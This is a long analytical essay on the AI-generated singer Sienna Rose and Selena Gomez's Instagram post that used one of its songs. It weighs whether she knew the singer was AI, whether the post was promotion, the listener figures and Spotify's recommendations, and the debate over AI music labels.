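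According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, content published before the rules took effect does not need a label added afterwards. The song Gomez used, "Where Your Warmth Begins", was already out by January, so the rules would not require a label for it.

### Whether AI tags should be compulsory

The best argument for compulsory tags is that listeners cannot reliably recognise AI-generated music by ear. In a survey that Deezer commissioned from Ipsos in November 2025, 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries failed to tell AI-generated from human-made music in a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. That result is odd, since random guessing would identify the real song a third of the time. Either the chosen songs were especially misleading or the scoring was stricter than Deezer's summary suggests. Listeners probably do struggle to tell the two kinds of music apart, but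 the 97% figure is not a reliable measure of how often they fail.

Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 80% of listeners in the survey's 2026 edition wanted labels on all AI music, including songs made only partly with AI. Deezer sells detection software and benefits from this result, but a majority would probably still favor labels under any neutral wording of the question.

Voluntary disclosure is least reliable when an artist wants to hide the use of AI. Nialler9's *Spotify to start tagging AI artists on the platform* gives the example of "Rubberz", a viral song by the rapper Fenix Flexin, who denied for two months that it involved AI. A co-founder of the AI music platform Treblo then said the song came from the platform. Flexin replied that he "never said I didn't use AI" and that it had nothing to do with the recording process. Spotify's AI Credits would have depended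 on Flexin's own account, and the persona badge would not have applied because he is a real person.

Spotify argues against a simple tag because it considers AI use "a spectrum, not a binary". A producer may use AI for a drum part or to clean up a vocal, and a tag that treats this like a fully generated song would also mislead listeners. The existing rules all set vague thresholds: "substantial part" for Bandcamp, "material portion" for Apple and "mainly" for IFPI Sweden.

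The international record-industry body IFPI and its American counterpart, the RIAA, have proposed two marks for recordings made with AI. A capital "AI" would mean that AI made all or most of a recording's creative elements, and a lower-case "ai" would mean that it played a smaller role. AI-generated lead vocals would be enough for the capital letters, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI music is already here*. If a person wrote every word of a song and had Suno sing it, the song would therefore get the capital "AI", which Jacub's team would presumably think unfair.

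Spotify's argument is convincing for songs made partly with AI, but it barely applies to Sienna Rose. If Deezer and Pex are right, a model produced the sound of the flagged songs, including the lead vocal. Two marks, or credits that name the AI-generated parts, would also address most of Spotify's objection without making disclosure voluntary.

Enforcement is harder. Apple's tags depend on what labels and distributors declare, and in March MacRumors saw no system for checking those declarations. Detection software can check them, but Stereogum quoted Spotify's warning in October that detection "will only get harder as generative AI evolves". At the error rate Deezer reports, its software could also wrongly flag up to nine of the roughly 90,000 human-made tracks that arrive each day. A compulsory system would need a quick way for wrongly flagged musicians to appeal.

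In 2025 Spotify promised not to rank songs lower because their makers had disclosed AI use. But it now stops recommending an AI persona as soon as the operator declares it, and if the operator says nothing, the recommendations continue until a reviewer notices.

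## Whether Gomez knew the singer was AI-generated

As of early December 2026, neither Gomez, a representative nor Benny Blanco is known to have commented publicly on "Where Your Warmth Begins". Without an explanation from Gomez's side of why the song was on the post or why it disappeared, any account of what she knew is inference.

Consequence, The A.V. Club and TechRadar all suggested that Gomez did not know the singer was AI-generated, but none of them quoted her or anyone who works for her. Consequence began its report with the song "seemingly fooling Selena Gomez", but the line under its headline read "Her music has already fooled Selena Gomez". The A.V. Club asked who would have guessed that the singer was AI-generated, and answered "Well, not Selena Gomez, it seems". TechRadar wrote, without hedging or giving a source, that the music had "managed to fool" celebrities including Gomez.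 All three guessed that she did not know because the song had been on the post and, in two cases, because it was later gone.

The BBC's article, which FBC News republished in Fiji as *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (2026), put Gomez among the "many others" who had "fallen for" the songs. "Fallen for" could mean that she liked them or that they deceived her, and using a song in an Instagram post is evidence only that she liked it. Inquirer Plus wrote that Gomez "was caught using" the song, which hints that she knew it was AI-generated, but nobody has shown that she did.

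Saying that Gomez was "fooled" also implies more than saying she "did not know", because it means she believed a real woman was singing. Someone who picks a soft soul ballad from a music library after hearing a few seconds of it may never form a belief about the singer.

### Four possibilities

When the post went up, Gomez may have known or suspected that the song was AI-generated, or she may have had no idea. Someone else may have chosen the song, in which case the same possibilities apply to that person, and Gomez may not have listened to the finished post.

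There is no evidence that Gomez had learned Sienna Rose was AI-generated, whether from a friend in the industry, an online discussion or Deezer's warning. Her own career and her marriage to a record producer gave her more chances than most people to hear about an AI act, but Sienna Rose was still obscure to many people who follow music, including the A.V. Club's writer, who had not heard the name before 14 January. Gomez may also have known, liked the song anyway and seen nothing wrong with using it.

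Whether Gomez suspected the singer was AI-generated is harder to test, because suspicion leaves no record. Elosi57, a TikTok music critic quoted by the BBC, liked the music but found it "very 'uncanny valley'", then looked up the profile and decided it was AI. Gomez could have had a similar doubt and not looked into it, but there is no evidence either way.

The most plausible possibility is that Gomez did not know the singer was AI-generated, though there is no direct evidence for this. It is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions. She could have heard the song, liked it and added it to some photographs, and Instagram probably shows only a title and a name. It does not require that anyone told her about the singer or that she ignored a warning.

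Someone else may have chosen the song, although an earlier comment suggests that Gomez has used her account personally. In August 2023, Complex reported that she had commented on another account's post to deny that her song "Single Soon" was about her former boyfriend, the singer The Weeknd, writing that this "couldn't be more false". An employee probably wouldn't have written that without being asked. But Gomez might answer gossip about a former boyfriend herself and still leave an employee to assemble a set of awards-night pictures, and the comment is more than two years older than the post. If an employee did choose the song, Gomez may have approved the photographs without playing the music.

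### What a search would have found on 12 January

Some online discussion about Sienna Rose came before Gomez's post. Rolling Stone reported that it started about a year earlier, but accounts of when it began differ.

Anyone who looked could find other clues that the singer was AI-generated. The BBC described a deactivated Instagram account full of similar portraits in the same hazy light. A Reddit user quoted by IBTimes UK checked Spotify's list of other artists the singer's fans liked. It was full of R&B acts that the user took to be AI, all of which had released music only in 2025 and had hundreds of thousands of monthly listeners. Another user opened the singer's Apple Music page and wrote that "it took me 5 seconds to realise it's AI". LaineyGossip, however, complained that listeners now needed "internet sleuth investigations" to find out whether a singer was real.

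The five-second story probably makes spotting the AI look easier than it was, because only people who spot an AI act post about it. The user may also have had doubts before opening the profile, which is when the five seconds began. Hindsight affects the critics too. The A.V. Club's writer thought Sienna Rose was about as obvious as an AI artist could be, but had learned of the singer and the accusation on the same day. TechRadar's writer ended up certain that the singer was artificial, but admitted that the music sounded convincing at first.

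VOI reported that Sienna Rose's Spotify profile carried a blue check mark, which a casual visitor could easily take as confirmation that the singer existed.

None of these clues appeared where users pick a song for an Instagram post. Gomez could have found out with a few minutes of searching, but that is little evidence that she did search, and people choosing background music seldom have a reason to.

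### Whether people can hear the difference

Unless Gomez looked the song up or someone told her, she could have recognised it as AI-generated only by ear. In the Deezer-Ipsos survey, only 3% of people could tell the two AI songs from the human one. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, even if people had to label each song separately and get all three right.

One possible explanation is that listeners tend to assume music is human. Suppose people call a song human 80% of the time, whatever it sounds like. Their chance of labeling the one human song and both AI songs correctly would be 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%, close to the survey's 3%. This is a guess about how the survey was scored. If it is right, the survey measured this tendency as well as people's ability to recognize AI music, and the tendency matters more for someone choosing a song with no reason to be suspicious.

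In a Brazilian experiment with a clearer design, *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played each listener four pairs of songs in June and July 2025. One song in every pair was AI-generated, usually with Suno, and had been shared by its maker on Reddit. The other was by an independent musician and came from a collection gathered in 2019, before Suno existed. Two pairs were random, and the other two matched songs that software had rated as sounding very similar. Listeners could name either song as the AI one, or answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell". The analysis covered 308 people who had passed an attention check with Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and had not heard any of the songs before.

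| Answers counted | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Listener named one song, random pairs | 53% |
| Listener named one song, similar pairs | 66% |
| Listener named one song, similar pairs with lyrics | 75% |
| All answers, including "both", "neither" and "can't tell" | 34% |

The 53% for random pairs is statistically no better than guessing. Similar pairs were easier, presumably because a human song in the same style gives listeners something to compare with. An X user quoted by the BBC had a similar experience. After the user had played Olivia Dean's music for two days, Spotify recommended Sienna Rose, who sounded similar but "more generic", and the user worked out after a few songs that she was AI.

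Someone choosing music for a set of photographs usually has no such comparison, so the result for random pairs is closer to their situation. Even that result probably overstates how well they would detect AI, because the participants knew they were listening for it and spent about three minutes on each pair.

Gomez is a professional singer, however, and musical experience did help. In the main statistical model, people who had played an instrument for over ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of a correct answer compared with people who had played for less than one. In a simpler model, which left out listening time and which kind of answer people gave, the odds were about 1.9 times as high, which would raise a listener's chance of being right from 34% to just under half. Formal musical education gave no clear advantage. Figueiredo and colleagues asked about instruments and not about singing,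 so it is uncertain how well this applies to Gomez. But vocal details were among the cues associated with correct answers, and a singer may be better than most people at hearing them.

For *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) used the generators Suno and Stable Audio to make 76 instrumental clips, each up to a minute long, in soul and other genres. They told one group of listeners to expect both human and AI music, although every clip was AI-generated, and asked them to rate each clip from 1 ("definitely AI") to 6 ("definitely human"). Soul averaged 3.60, just on the human side of the 3.5 midpoint, while dubstep, an electronic genre, averaged 2.54. The differences between genres were not statistically significant overall, so soul's high ranking could be due to chance. The generators differed much more clearly, with Suno's clips averaging 3.64 and Stable Audio's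 2.88.

The listeners were thus split almost evenly over Suno's music, even though they had been warned. The clips had no vocals, which removed some of the cues that helped in the Brazilian test. But the clips came from Suno 3.5, and Suno had released newer versions by the time most of Sienna Rose's songs appeared.

Stammer and colleagues also found that the clips people liked more tended to be the ones they thought more human, with a correlation of 0.78 (1 would be a perfect match). Liking a clip may make it seem more human, or the reverse, or good production may cause both. Whoever added "Where Your Warmth Begins" to the post presumably liked it, so they may have been less likely than an average listener to suspect it was AI-generated.

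There is less evidence on trained musicians. Stammer and colleagues summarise work by Déguernel and colleagues (2022) in which Irish folk musicians recognised AI-composed tunes mainly by too much repetition and rigid or unnatural structure. That work predates Suno, and the musicians were specialists judging a tradition they knew well.

These results make it quite believable that Gomez heard nothing wrong with the song. They cannot show that she didn't know the singer was AI-generated, because they measure only what people can tell by ear. Even if 97 people in 100 cannot hear the difference, any of them could learn it from a friend. Listeners who are right two times in three can't be sure of their answers, so if Gomez had only the sound to go on, she would probably have had no more than a suspicion.

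### The inference from the removal

The removal is the main reason people give for thinking that Gomez did not know. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The song disappeared from the post as questions about Sienna Rose spread.
2. Someone who knew that the song was AI-generated, and did not mind, would have left it there.
3. Therefore Gomez did not know.

Step 1 is plausible, but step 3 does not follow, because whoever removed the song could have known the singer was AI-generated and minded. Steps 1 and 2 at most rule out that this person knew and did not mind.

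Someone might be comfortable with an AI-generated song and still be embarrassed when strangers point it out. Gomez could therefore have known about the singer when she posted the song and started to mind only later. This possibility weakens one defense of the argument, that she would not have posted the song if she had known and minded. On 12 January few people connected her with AI music, but a day later an X user named her in a post about an AI artist.

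Gomez might also have removed the song to avoid a row. In January 2025 she posted a video of herself crying over immigration arrests in the United States, then deleted it and posted a message that read "Apparently it's not okay to show empathy for people", the news site SAN reported. She knew what was in that video when she posted it and still deleted it, so removing the song does not show that she was unaware it was AI-generated.

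The argument also holds only if Gomez herself decided to remove the song, and it is not known whether she did. A publicist who saw the complaints could have removed it without asking what Gomez had known. The removal would then reflect the publicist's view of the publicity.

The song's removal is only weak evidence that Gomez did not know the singer was AI-generated, because a person who had known might also have taken it down. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that, before hearing of the removal, somebody thinks it 80% likely that Gomez did not know, and also thinks that a person who had not known would remove the song 80% of the time. If a person who had known would remove it half the time, the removal raises the likelihood that Gomez did not know from 80% to about 86%. If such a person would remove it only one time in ten, the likelihood rises to 97%. One in ten seems too low,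 since people often remove posts out of embarrassment or to avoid a fuss.

Her silence is even weaker evidence of whether she knew. Gomez does sometimes respond in public, as she did within days of the rumour about "Single Soon" and after deleting the video in 2025. If she had not known, she could have said so, but that would have given outlets a second story about the song. She would have had the same reason to keep quiet if she had known.

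### Gomez's remarks on AI in 2023

On 16 June 2023 an Instagram account posted a version of The Weeknd's "Starboy" sung by an AI clone of Gomez's voice. Gomez came across it nearly two months later, according to American Songwriter. Her whole comment was "Scary", as reported in NECN's *Who says Selena Gomez isn't a stargirl?*

She said more about AI on 19 September that year, at a conference on music and health in West Hollywood, while film and television writers and actors were on strike partly over AI. "It terrifies me, to be honest, the whole AI thing", she said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Selena Gomez says massive Instagram following is ‘big responsibility’* (2023). She added that nobody in her field wanted to rely on a computer to tell their story, and that AI could never replace what a person can write.

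Gomez's description of an AI clone of her voice as "scary" is weak evidence that she would never knowingly have posted an AI-generated song. A clone copies a particular person's voice without permission, and Gomez had reason to dislike hearing her own voice sing words she had never sung, whatever she thought of AI music in general. Sienna Rose is not known to copy any one singer's voice.

The September remark is better evidence because it covers AI in creative work generally. But it was mostly about writing, and Gomez had more than two years to change her mind before the Golden Globes.

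Her unease makes it less likely that she chose the song knowing it was AI-generated, but it also makes the removal weaker evidence of whether she knew. If she did know, having called AI terrifying would have given her an extra reason to take the song down once people noticed. Disliking AI music also doesn't help anyone recognise it. In the Brazilian experiment, people who already knew about AI music services were better at picking out the AI song, and neither of Gomez's remarks shows how familiar she was with those services.

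## Whether the post was promotion, and whether it made Sienna Rose more popular

Calling Gomez's post "promotion" can mean that she was trying to make Sienna Rose more popular, or that the post had that effect, whether or not she intended it. Writers who treated the post as promotion seldom made clear which they meant. The first meaning depends on what the post communicated and whether anyone paid for it. The published listener figures offer a partial test of the second.

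### Incidental use, endorsement and payment

A song in an Instagram post is incidental when it accompanies something else and the post shows nothing about it except that someone chose it. It becomes an endorsement when the audience takes the post to mean that the person approves of the song or the singer. An endorsement may be unpaid, as when a fan recommends a record, or paid, with money or anything else of value.

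US advertising rules deal mainly with paid promotion. The Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices deceptive advertising, explains them in its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023. The Guides define an endorsement as an advertising or promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views of someone other than the advertiser. Even a tag in a social media post can count, without any words of praise. Endorsers must clearly disclose any "material connection" with the seller that the audience would not expect, such as a fee, a free product or a family tie.

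Under the Guides, a person who likes a record and has no connection with its seller can recommend it without disclosing anything. The question about Gomez's post is therefore whether she had a connection with whoever releases Sienna Rose's music, and there is no evidence that she did. No outlet reported a fee, a gift, a request from a label or any business link with Broke or Nostalgic Records. No outlet described a paid-partnership notice on the post either, but that is weak evidence because someone hiding a payment would leave the notice off.

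### What the post communicated

Instagram shows a background track's title and artist on the post, and tapping them opens a page for the song. The post therefore gave Sienna Rose some publicity, whether or not anyone intended it. But the post was about an evening at the Golden Globes, and no outlet quoted any remark from it about the music.

Journalists described the post in very different terms. Consequence called the song "background", while The A.V. Club called the post "a casual co-sign", meaning a public show of approval. The Lagos Review's *Is your new favourite singer even real?* went further, calling it "a brief endorsement". Free Malaysia Today's *Is singer Sienna Rose real or just really good code* (2026) said the post was "further amplifying her visibility".

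Some people took the post as a judgement on the music. Music Musings and Such's *Plastic Roses* reproduces a Rolling Stone passage quoting a Threads user, who cited the song's ability to "fool someone like Selena Gomez" as a sign of how polished it was. That reading is reasonable up to a point, since people rarely set their photographs to a song they dislike, and a singer's taste in songs carries more weight than most people's. But viewers could infer only slight approval, because the post showed only that someone, possibly an employee, thought the song went with some pictures.

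The post would clearly have been an unpaid endorsement if Gomez's caption had praised the singer's voice. If the label had also given her a gift, the endorsement would have been a paid one, and she would have had to disclose the gift. If the song had been one of her own, the post would plainly have been promotion, but she would have had nothing to disclose because her followers would have expected the connection. If Instagram had played the song without showing a title or a name, hardly anyone could have found the singer through the post.

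The post was closest to incidental use, with a faint suggestion of approval. "Endorsement" is too strong a word unless someone finds an unreported caption or payment. Whether the post made Sienna Rose more popular is a separate question, because a film can make a song a hit even if the director never thought about the singer.

### The listener figures

The earliest published figures for Sienna Rose's monthly listeners date from two days after the 12 January post, so they can't be used to compare her audience before and after it. Rolling Stone reported 2.6 million, a figure that Music Musings and Such reproduced. Later figures come from news articles and, in one case, from the caption of a TikTok video by the South African outlet Newsroom ZA.

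| Date | Monthly listeners on Spotify | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2026 | 2.6 million | Rolling Stone, in Music Musings and Such |
| 14 January | 2.7 million | Consequence |
| 18 January | 3.1 million | VOI |
| 21 January | 3.2 million | The Star |
| Probably late January | 3.4 million | Newsroom ZA, in iMusician |
| After 17 January | 3.6 million | TechRadar |
| By mid-February | nearly 4 million | Lainey Gossip |
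| September 2026 | 438,000 | RouteNote |

All of these figures are rounded, and some may have been a day or more old when they appeared. They rose by roughly half within about a month and then fell by almost 90%. The Threads user who mentioned Gomez also wrote of "millions of daily listeners", but nobody has published a daily count.

### What the post could have added

The 2.6 million listeners counted on 14 January included everyone who had played Sienna Rose since 18 December. Gomez's post was at most three days old by then. To account for even half of those listeners, it would have had to send about 1.3 million people who had not played the act in the previous weeks from Instagram to Spotify, which is as many people as had liked the post. Most people who like a set of photographs don't look up the music, so most of the listeners must have come from somewhere else.

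A rougher estimate uses the later growth. The count rose from 2.6 million to 3.1 million in four days, a net gain of about 125,000 listeners a day. If it had already been growing at that rate since 12 January, it would have gained about 375,000 listeners in the three days up to the first figure, or 14% of that figure. Sienna Rose would then have had more than 2.2 million listeners before Gomez posted.

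The net gain also understates how many new listeners arrived. Between 14 and 18 January, the 28-day window moved forward four days. The count dropped everyone whose only plays were between 18 and 21 December and added everyone who played a song between 15 and 18 January for the first time in at least four weeks. If, hypothetically, 200,000 people dropped out, 700,000 must have joined.

The rise between 14 and 18 January cannot have come mainly from people hearing the song on Gomez's page. Her Instagram following is easily large enough to have sent half a million listeners, who would be little more than 0.1% of it, but the song had gone from the post by 14 January. Anyone who heard it there and looked it up straight away was already in that day's figure. A few people may have remembered the name and searched for it later.

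Any direct effect would have shown up on 12 and 13 January, but no published figure covers those two days separately, so it may have been large or close to nothing. Lainey Gossip invited readers to "imagine the boost the track got" from Gomez, but only Spotify and the act's distributor could have known the size of any boost.

By 13 January, the day after the post, an X user had described three Sienna Rose songs as charting. A place on the Viral 50 depended on recent growth, so all three must have been spreading. Gomez had used only "Where Your Warmth Begins", and her post might have pushed that song up the chart, but it is a poor explanation for "Into the Blue" and "Safe With You". Viewers would have had to find the act, play its other songs and lift them into the ranking within about a day.

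"Into the Blue" also stayed well ahead as the act's most popular song. It had passed five million plays when the BBC wrote about it on 17 January. Agustin's *Sienna Rose and the AI that fooled our ears*, published by 24 January at the latest, gave over 6.5 million. Both figures are rounded down, but they suggest roughly 200,000 plays a day, against an average of about 45,000 a day since late September. Something made people play the song several times as often as before, although Gomez had not used it.

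Daily play counts for the three songs would largely settle the question. If the post had a strong direct effect, plays of "Where Your Warmth Begins" should have jumped on 12 January while the other two songs continued as before, and the gap should have narrowed after the song was removed from the post. If the press coverage mattered more, plays of all three should have jumped from 14 January. A steady climb that began before the Golden Globes would point to Spotify's recommendations.

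### Spotify's recommendations

Recommendations are the best explanation for the listeners Sienna Rose already had. Some heard the singer after playing Olivia Dean, and Lainey Gossip mentioned others who got the suggestion from Spotify because they liked Norah Jones. *ChatGPT has a place on your playlist*, an article in Boston College's student newspaper, The Heights, reported that many listeners found the songs through Discover Weekly, a personal playlist that Spotify compiles automatically. The article gave no numbers and the other accounts are also anecdotal, but they agree, and all of these listeners found the singer without Gomez.

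Glenn McDonald, a former data engineer at Spotify, told Rolling Stone in 2025 that the prominence of AI artists reflected a move away from algorithms that rely on what people listen to. He said newer systems can choose songs "based on characteristics of their audio".

The older method recommends a song because people with similar tastes have played it, so it has no basis for recommending a song nobody has played. A system that compares how songs sound can match an unknown artist's song to a famous one on the day of release. If a generator produces soft, piano-led soul that resembles Olivia Dean's, such a system may well recommend it to her listeners. An operator who releases 45 tracks in ten weeks has 45 chances for this to happen.

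McDonald no longer works at Spotify, and made this remark about AI artists in general before most people had heard of Sienna Rose. It doesn't show which system recommended these songs. McDonald later said, in a comment iMusician quoted, that the act was "being promoted in the same space as real music", referring to promotion by Spotify, not Gomez.

The Star reported that Spotify told the BBC it does not promote or penalise tracks made with AI tools. This is compatible with McDonald's account, because a system that ignores how a song was made can still recommend an AI-generated song thousands of times if its sound suits listeners. On most days, those recommendations would reach more people than an Instagram post that carried the song for two days at most.

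The numbers also look like the result of recommendations. Even if all five million plays of "Into the Blue" had come in the 28 days before 14 January, monthly listeners would have played it fewer than two times each on average. Devoted fans replay their favourite song far more than that, while people who let a playlist run might hear it once and never learn the singer's name.

### Other acts, TikTok and bots

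Sienna Rose also collaborated with other acts. The Heights named Let Babylon Burn and Imani Dawn, and found both in the "Fans Also Like" list on the singer's Spotify page. Let Babylon Burn had 756,000 monthly listeners, according to Geo News' *Who's Sienna Rose?*. A joint track can introduce each act to the other's audience. If Spotify credits a play to both acts, the listener is also added to both totals, even if they looked for neither act. The number of listeners the acts share is unknown.

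TikTok probably mattered more after the exposure than before it. The video in which the supposed singer answers the rumours had 2.3 million views when TechRadar saw it. It used "Where Your Warmth Begins" as its soundtrack, so any rise in that song's plays in late January could have come from the video. The account had only 3,867 followers at the time, about one for every 600 views. This suggests that people came to inspect the singer and left, although new accounts often have few followers.

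TechRadar's writer also found it odd that an act "surpassing the likes of" Djo, A$AP Rocky and PinkPantheress in the Spotify charts had such a small following. But the chart in question was the viral chart, which is not a ranking of the most-played songs.

iMusician thought it "likely" that bots had driven the early plays and that Spotify's algorithm then recommended the songs to real listeners. It offered no evidence specific to Sienna Rose. Fraud is common in AI-generated music as a whole, but it usually works differently. Agustin quoted Clovis McEvoy of the World Intellectual Property Organization, who explained that fraudsters upload huge numbers of songs and stream each one only a few thousand times. They try to avoid millions of sudden plays for an unknown act, because streaming services notice.

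Monthly listeners are also harder to fake than plays. A thousand bot accounts can play a song five million times, but they add only a thousand to the listener count. Bots may have helped the songs early on, but they are unlikely to account for most of the 2.6 million listeners.

### Curiosity and the press coverage

Rolling Stone's article said the post had "reignited" the debate about the singer, and BBC News connected it with growing curiosity about who the singer was. Neither claim is about people enjoying the music. The post linked a celebrity to a little-noticed argument, which gave newspapers a reason to write about an anonymous soul act on Spotify that they would not otherwise have covered.

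Monthly listener figures make it hard to distinguish curiosity from interest in the music, because a reader who plays thirty seconds of "Into the Blue" to hear whether it sounds artificial counts the same as any other listener. The viral charts had a similar limitation, since sharing a song to complain about it apparently counted as much as sharing it to recommend it.

The dates fit this explanation well. The count rose by 100,000 or more a day between 14 and 18 January, when Rolling Stone, the BBC and many others published their reports. Over the next three days it rose by closer to 30,000 a day, a slowdown too large for rounding to explain.

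The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band that caused a similar fuss in the summer of 2025, found listeners without a celebrity post. GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) reported that its songs reached people through Discover Weekly and other users' playlists, some with hundreds of thousands of followers. Reddit users who kept hearing the band looked it up and found almost nothing. The band had about 300,000 monthly listeners when one of those users suggested that everything about it was generated, according to Can't Get Much Higher's *An AI Band Went Viral. So What?*.

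The Velvet Sundown's audience grew after the coverage began, from more than half a million monthly listeners in Louder's *There's a band with more than half a million monthly listeners* to 750,000 in RouteNote's *Mystery of The Velvet Sundown and their 750k Monthly Listeners*, which found the number still rising. According to Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown*, the people behind the band admitted on 3 July that they had used AI. Ohio University's *Your new favorite band may be AI* (2025) put the audience at a million, and iMusician mentioned a reported peak of about 1.4 million. By September it had fallen to 400,000, according to Universidad Politécnica de Madrid's *AI impact on the music industry* (2025), which raised the question of how many of those listeners were interested in the music and how many were merely curious about AI.

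So exposure alone at least tripled the band's listeners, and perhaps multiplied them by nearly five. Sienna Rose's rise from 2.6 million to almost four million is modest by comparison. On 14 January, Consequence had predicted that her number would drop as more people learned she wasn't human, citing The Velvet Sundown as a precedent. Her number did eventually drop, but both acts gained listeners first.

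In September 2025 The Velvet Sundown still had more listeners than before it was exposed, but by September 2026 Sienna Rose had 438,000, about a sixth of the 2.6 million she had when the story broke. Curious visitors leaving cannot explain that drop, because most of the 2.6 million were already listening before the story attracted them. Whatever had been bringing in the original audience must have largely stopped.

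Recommendations are also the obvious candidate for explaining the fall. Spotify had announced in August that it would stop recommending badged AI personas to most listeners. In October it disclosed that it had removed 50 million tracks it regarded as "slop and spam" from recommendations, without necessarily deleting them (Holt, 2026, *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*). It is not publicly known whether either measure affected Sienna Rose. The fall may also have begun months earlier, because listeners who had learned the songs were AI-generated skipped them and the algorithm then recommended them less.

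Recommendations can bring an artist a large audience without making those listeners fans. Louder made this point about The Velvet Sundown, whose songs appeared in playlists alongside songs by the Beatles and Taylor Swift and reached people who had not been looking for the band.

This makes it harder to call Gomez's post a gain for the act. The post probably brought some listeners directly and certainly helped to start the coverage that brought many more. But people also learned from that coverage that the singer was very probably invented, which may have driven away the quiet, steady audience the act had before. Without the post, Sienna Rose might have kept two million inattentive listeners for longer. However, the X user who started the public argument was complaining about the three charting songs as well as about Gomez, and somebody would probably have noticed those songs sooner or later.

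### What the listeners were worth

The BBC estimated in January that the songs were earning about £2,000 a week in royalties. Eastern Eye and The Lagos Review repeated the figure correctly. Geo News reported it as £2,000 a day, seven times as much, and The Heights said the BBC's estimate was $2,302 a month, roughly a fifth of the original.

Royalty rates give a rough check on all three. The video-editing company Kapwing estimated that the ten biggest AI acts on Spotify had earned $2.38 million from about 595 million plays, according to Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* (2026). That is $0.004 a play, which is probably a rate Kapwing assumed rather than measured.

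| Reported royalties | Plays needed in 28 days | Plays per listener, at 2.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2,302 a month | about 0.6 million | 0.2 |
| £2,000 a week | about 2.7 million | 1 |
| £2,000 a day | about 19 million | 7 |

The monthly figure is far too low, since everyone in the count has by definition played at least one song. The BBC's estimate requires only one play per listener, so it looks cautious, particularly for the second half of January, when "Into the Blue" alone may have been earning more than that. Geo News gave no basis for its daily figure, which is most likely a copying mistake, although the seven plays per listener it implies are possible for an act at its peak.

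These sums also bear on whether anyone would have paid for the post. At $0.004 a play, half a million new listeners who each played one song would have brought in $2,000, before any label or distributor took its share. Each would have had to play hundreds of songs for the royalties to cover the kind of fee that a star with more than 400 million followers can charge for an advertisement.

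## How listeners, critics and musicians reacted

Gomez received little of the published criticism. Most of it went to Sienna Rose and to Spotify, which was still recommending the songs.

### Reactions to Gomez

The clearest rebuke of Gomez came from The A.V. Club, whose writer had hoped that "someone with an actual career in music" would be more careful about giving AI acts a platform. The writer assumed that Gomez had picked the song, and criticized her in only one sentence of an article that was much harsher about the act and its listeners.

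Others were more forgiving. The BBC's report, as republished by FBC News, described listeners who had realised that Rose was AI-generated, then introduced Gomez with the words "To be fair". Lainey Gossip could not fault anyone "for not bothering to check whether the singer was human", and gave Gomez as an example. It explained that until very recently, people would not have thought to check this about a musician.

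None of these articles quoted a fan defending Gomez or a musician commenting on the post. The post had over a million likes, so both kinds of comment probably exist, but the published reactions to Gomez come almost entirely from journalists.

### Reactions to Sienna Rose

Listeners were mostly disappointed. "Please tell me she's real", one wrote on Threads. A Bluesky user quoted by the BBC was sorry to hear the news because the music "isn't BAD", but agreed with someone else that "once you know then it sounds soulless". The broadcaster Gemma Cairney asked on BBC Radio 4 whether some of the soul was missing from the soul music.

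Critics disagreed about the songs themselves. The A.V. Club described the production as hollow and the writing as repetitive. Inquirer Plus knew that Deezer had flagged the music and still called "Into the Blue" an "undeniably good track".

Lainey Gossip found the songs decent, at least on first listen, and objected mainly to the unfairness to human musicians. Its writer felt for those who busk on street corners, spend months in talks with agents or hope for a reshare from someone like Gomez, but never get a fraction of Sienna Rose's audience.

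The persona changed from a white folk singer to a Black soul singer, so the act is also open to the criticism that unknown people are making money from the look and sound of Black women. The A.V. Club, the BBC, Stereogum and Lainey Gossip did not raise this criticism. It is harder to assess without knowing who runs the act, but the operators did drop the white versions and keep the Black one once it had found an audience.

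### Reactions to Spotify

Stereogum noted that Spotify had promised to clean up AI "slop" and said the company was not doing a great job. In Gizmodo, James Pero saw the act as evidence that Spotify might be unable to tell which AI music to take down. The English composer Michael Price, quoted in The Times, called Sienna Rose "sickening" and a striking example of how listeners trust streaming services to pick music by real musicians.

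Price's criticism is the most persuasive of these. Spotify's rules allowed AI-generated music, so leaving the songs up did not break them unless the songs also counted as spam or impersonation. Deezer had flagged many of the songs, which suggests that Spotify was more unwilling than unable to identify the act. But Spotify presented the songs to people who had not asked for them, without saying they were AI-generated.

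Lainey Gossip suspected a deliberate attempt to replace human artists, who want royalties, with robots that don't have to pay for food or rent. There is no evidence of such a plan, and avoiding royalties is a doubtful motive because the people who run AI acts collect them too.

### Whether Gomez should have checked the song

The A.V. Club did not spell out why Gomez should have been more careful. A full version of the argument might go like this:

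1. A post to more than 400 million followers sends attention, and perhaps money, to whoever made the song.
2. AI acts compete with human musicians for both.
3. Musicians owe one another some care.
4. A brief check would have raised doubts about Sienna Rose.
5. So Gomez should have checked.

The claim about attention is sound because Instagram showed the singer's name, but nobody has measured how many listeners or how much money the post brought in.

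The effect of competition is harder to assess. The BBC wrote that AI acts now compete with genuine musicians, and contrasted the almost free launch of Sienna Rose with K-pop, where labels invest an average of £750,000 in each member of a group. At the BBC's estimate of £2,000 a week, the act would need about seven years to earn that much. K-pop is an extreme comparison, because a soul singer with a microphone at home can release a song for far less. Still, when Spotify follows an Olivia Dean playlist with Sienna Rose, a human newcomer loses that place. Gomez's post probably did such a newcomer very little harm, because whoever chose the music might otherwise have picked a famous song or one of Gomez's own.

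Musicians disagree about how much of a threat AI music is. In 2025 Paul McCartney, Kate Bush, Annie Lennox and others released a silent album to protest against companies that train AI on copyrighted work without permission. A year earlier the British singer Raye told the BBC that fans would always choose real music and that there was "no reason to feel a threat".

A musician who sees AI acts as a threat might accept a duty not to promote them knowingly, but a duty to investigate every song before using it is much more demanding. The best reason to hold Gomez to that stricter duty is the size of her audience, but the same reason would apply equally to a footballer with as many followers.

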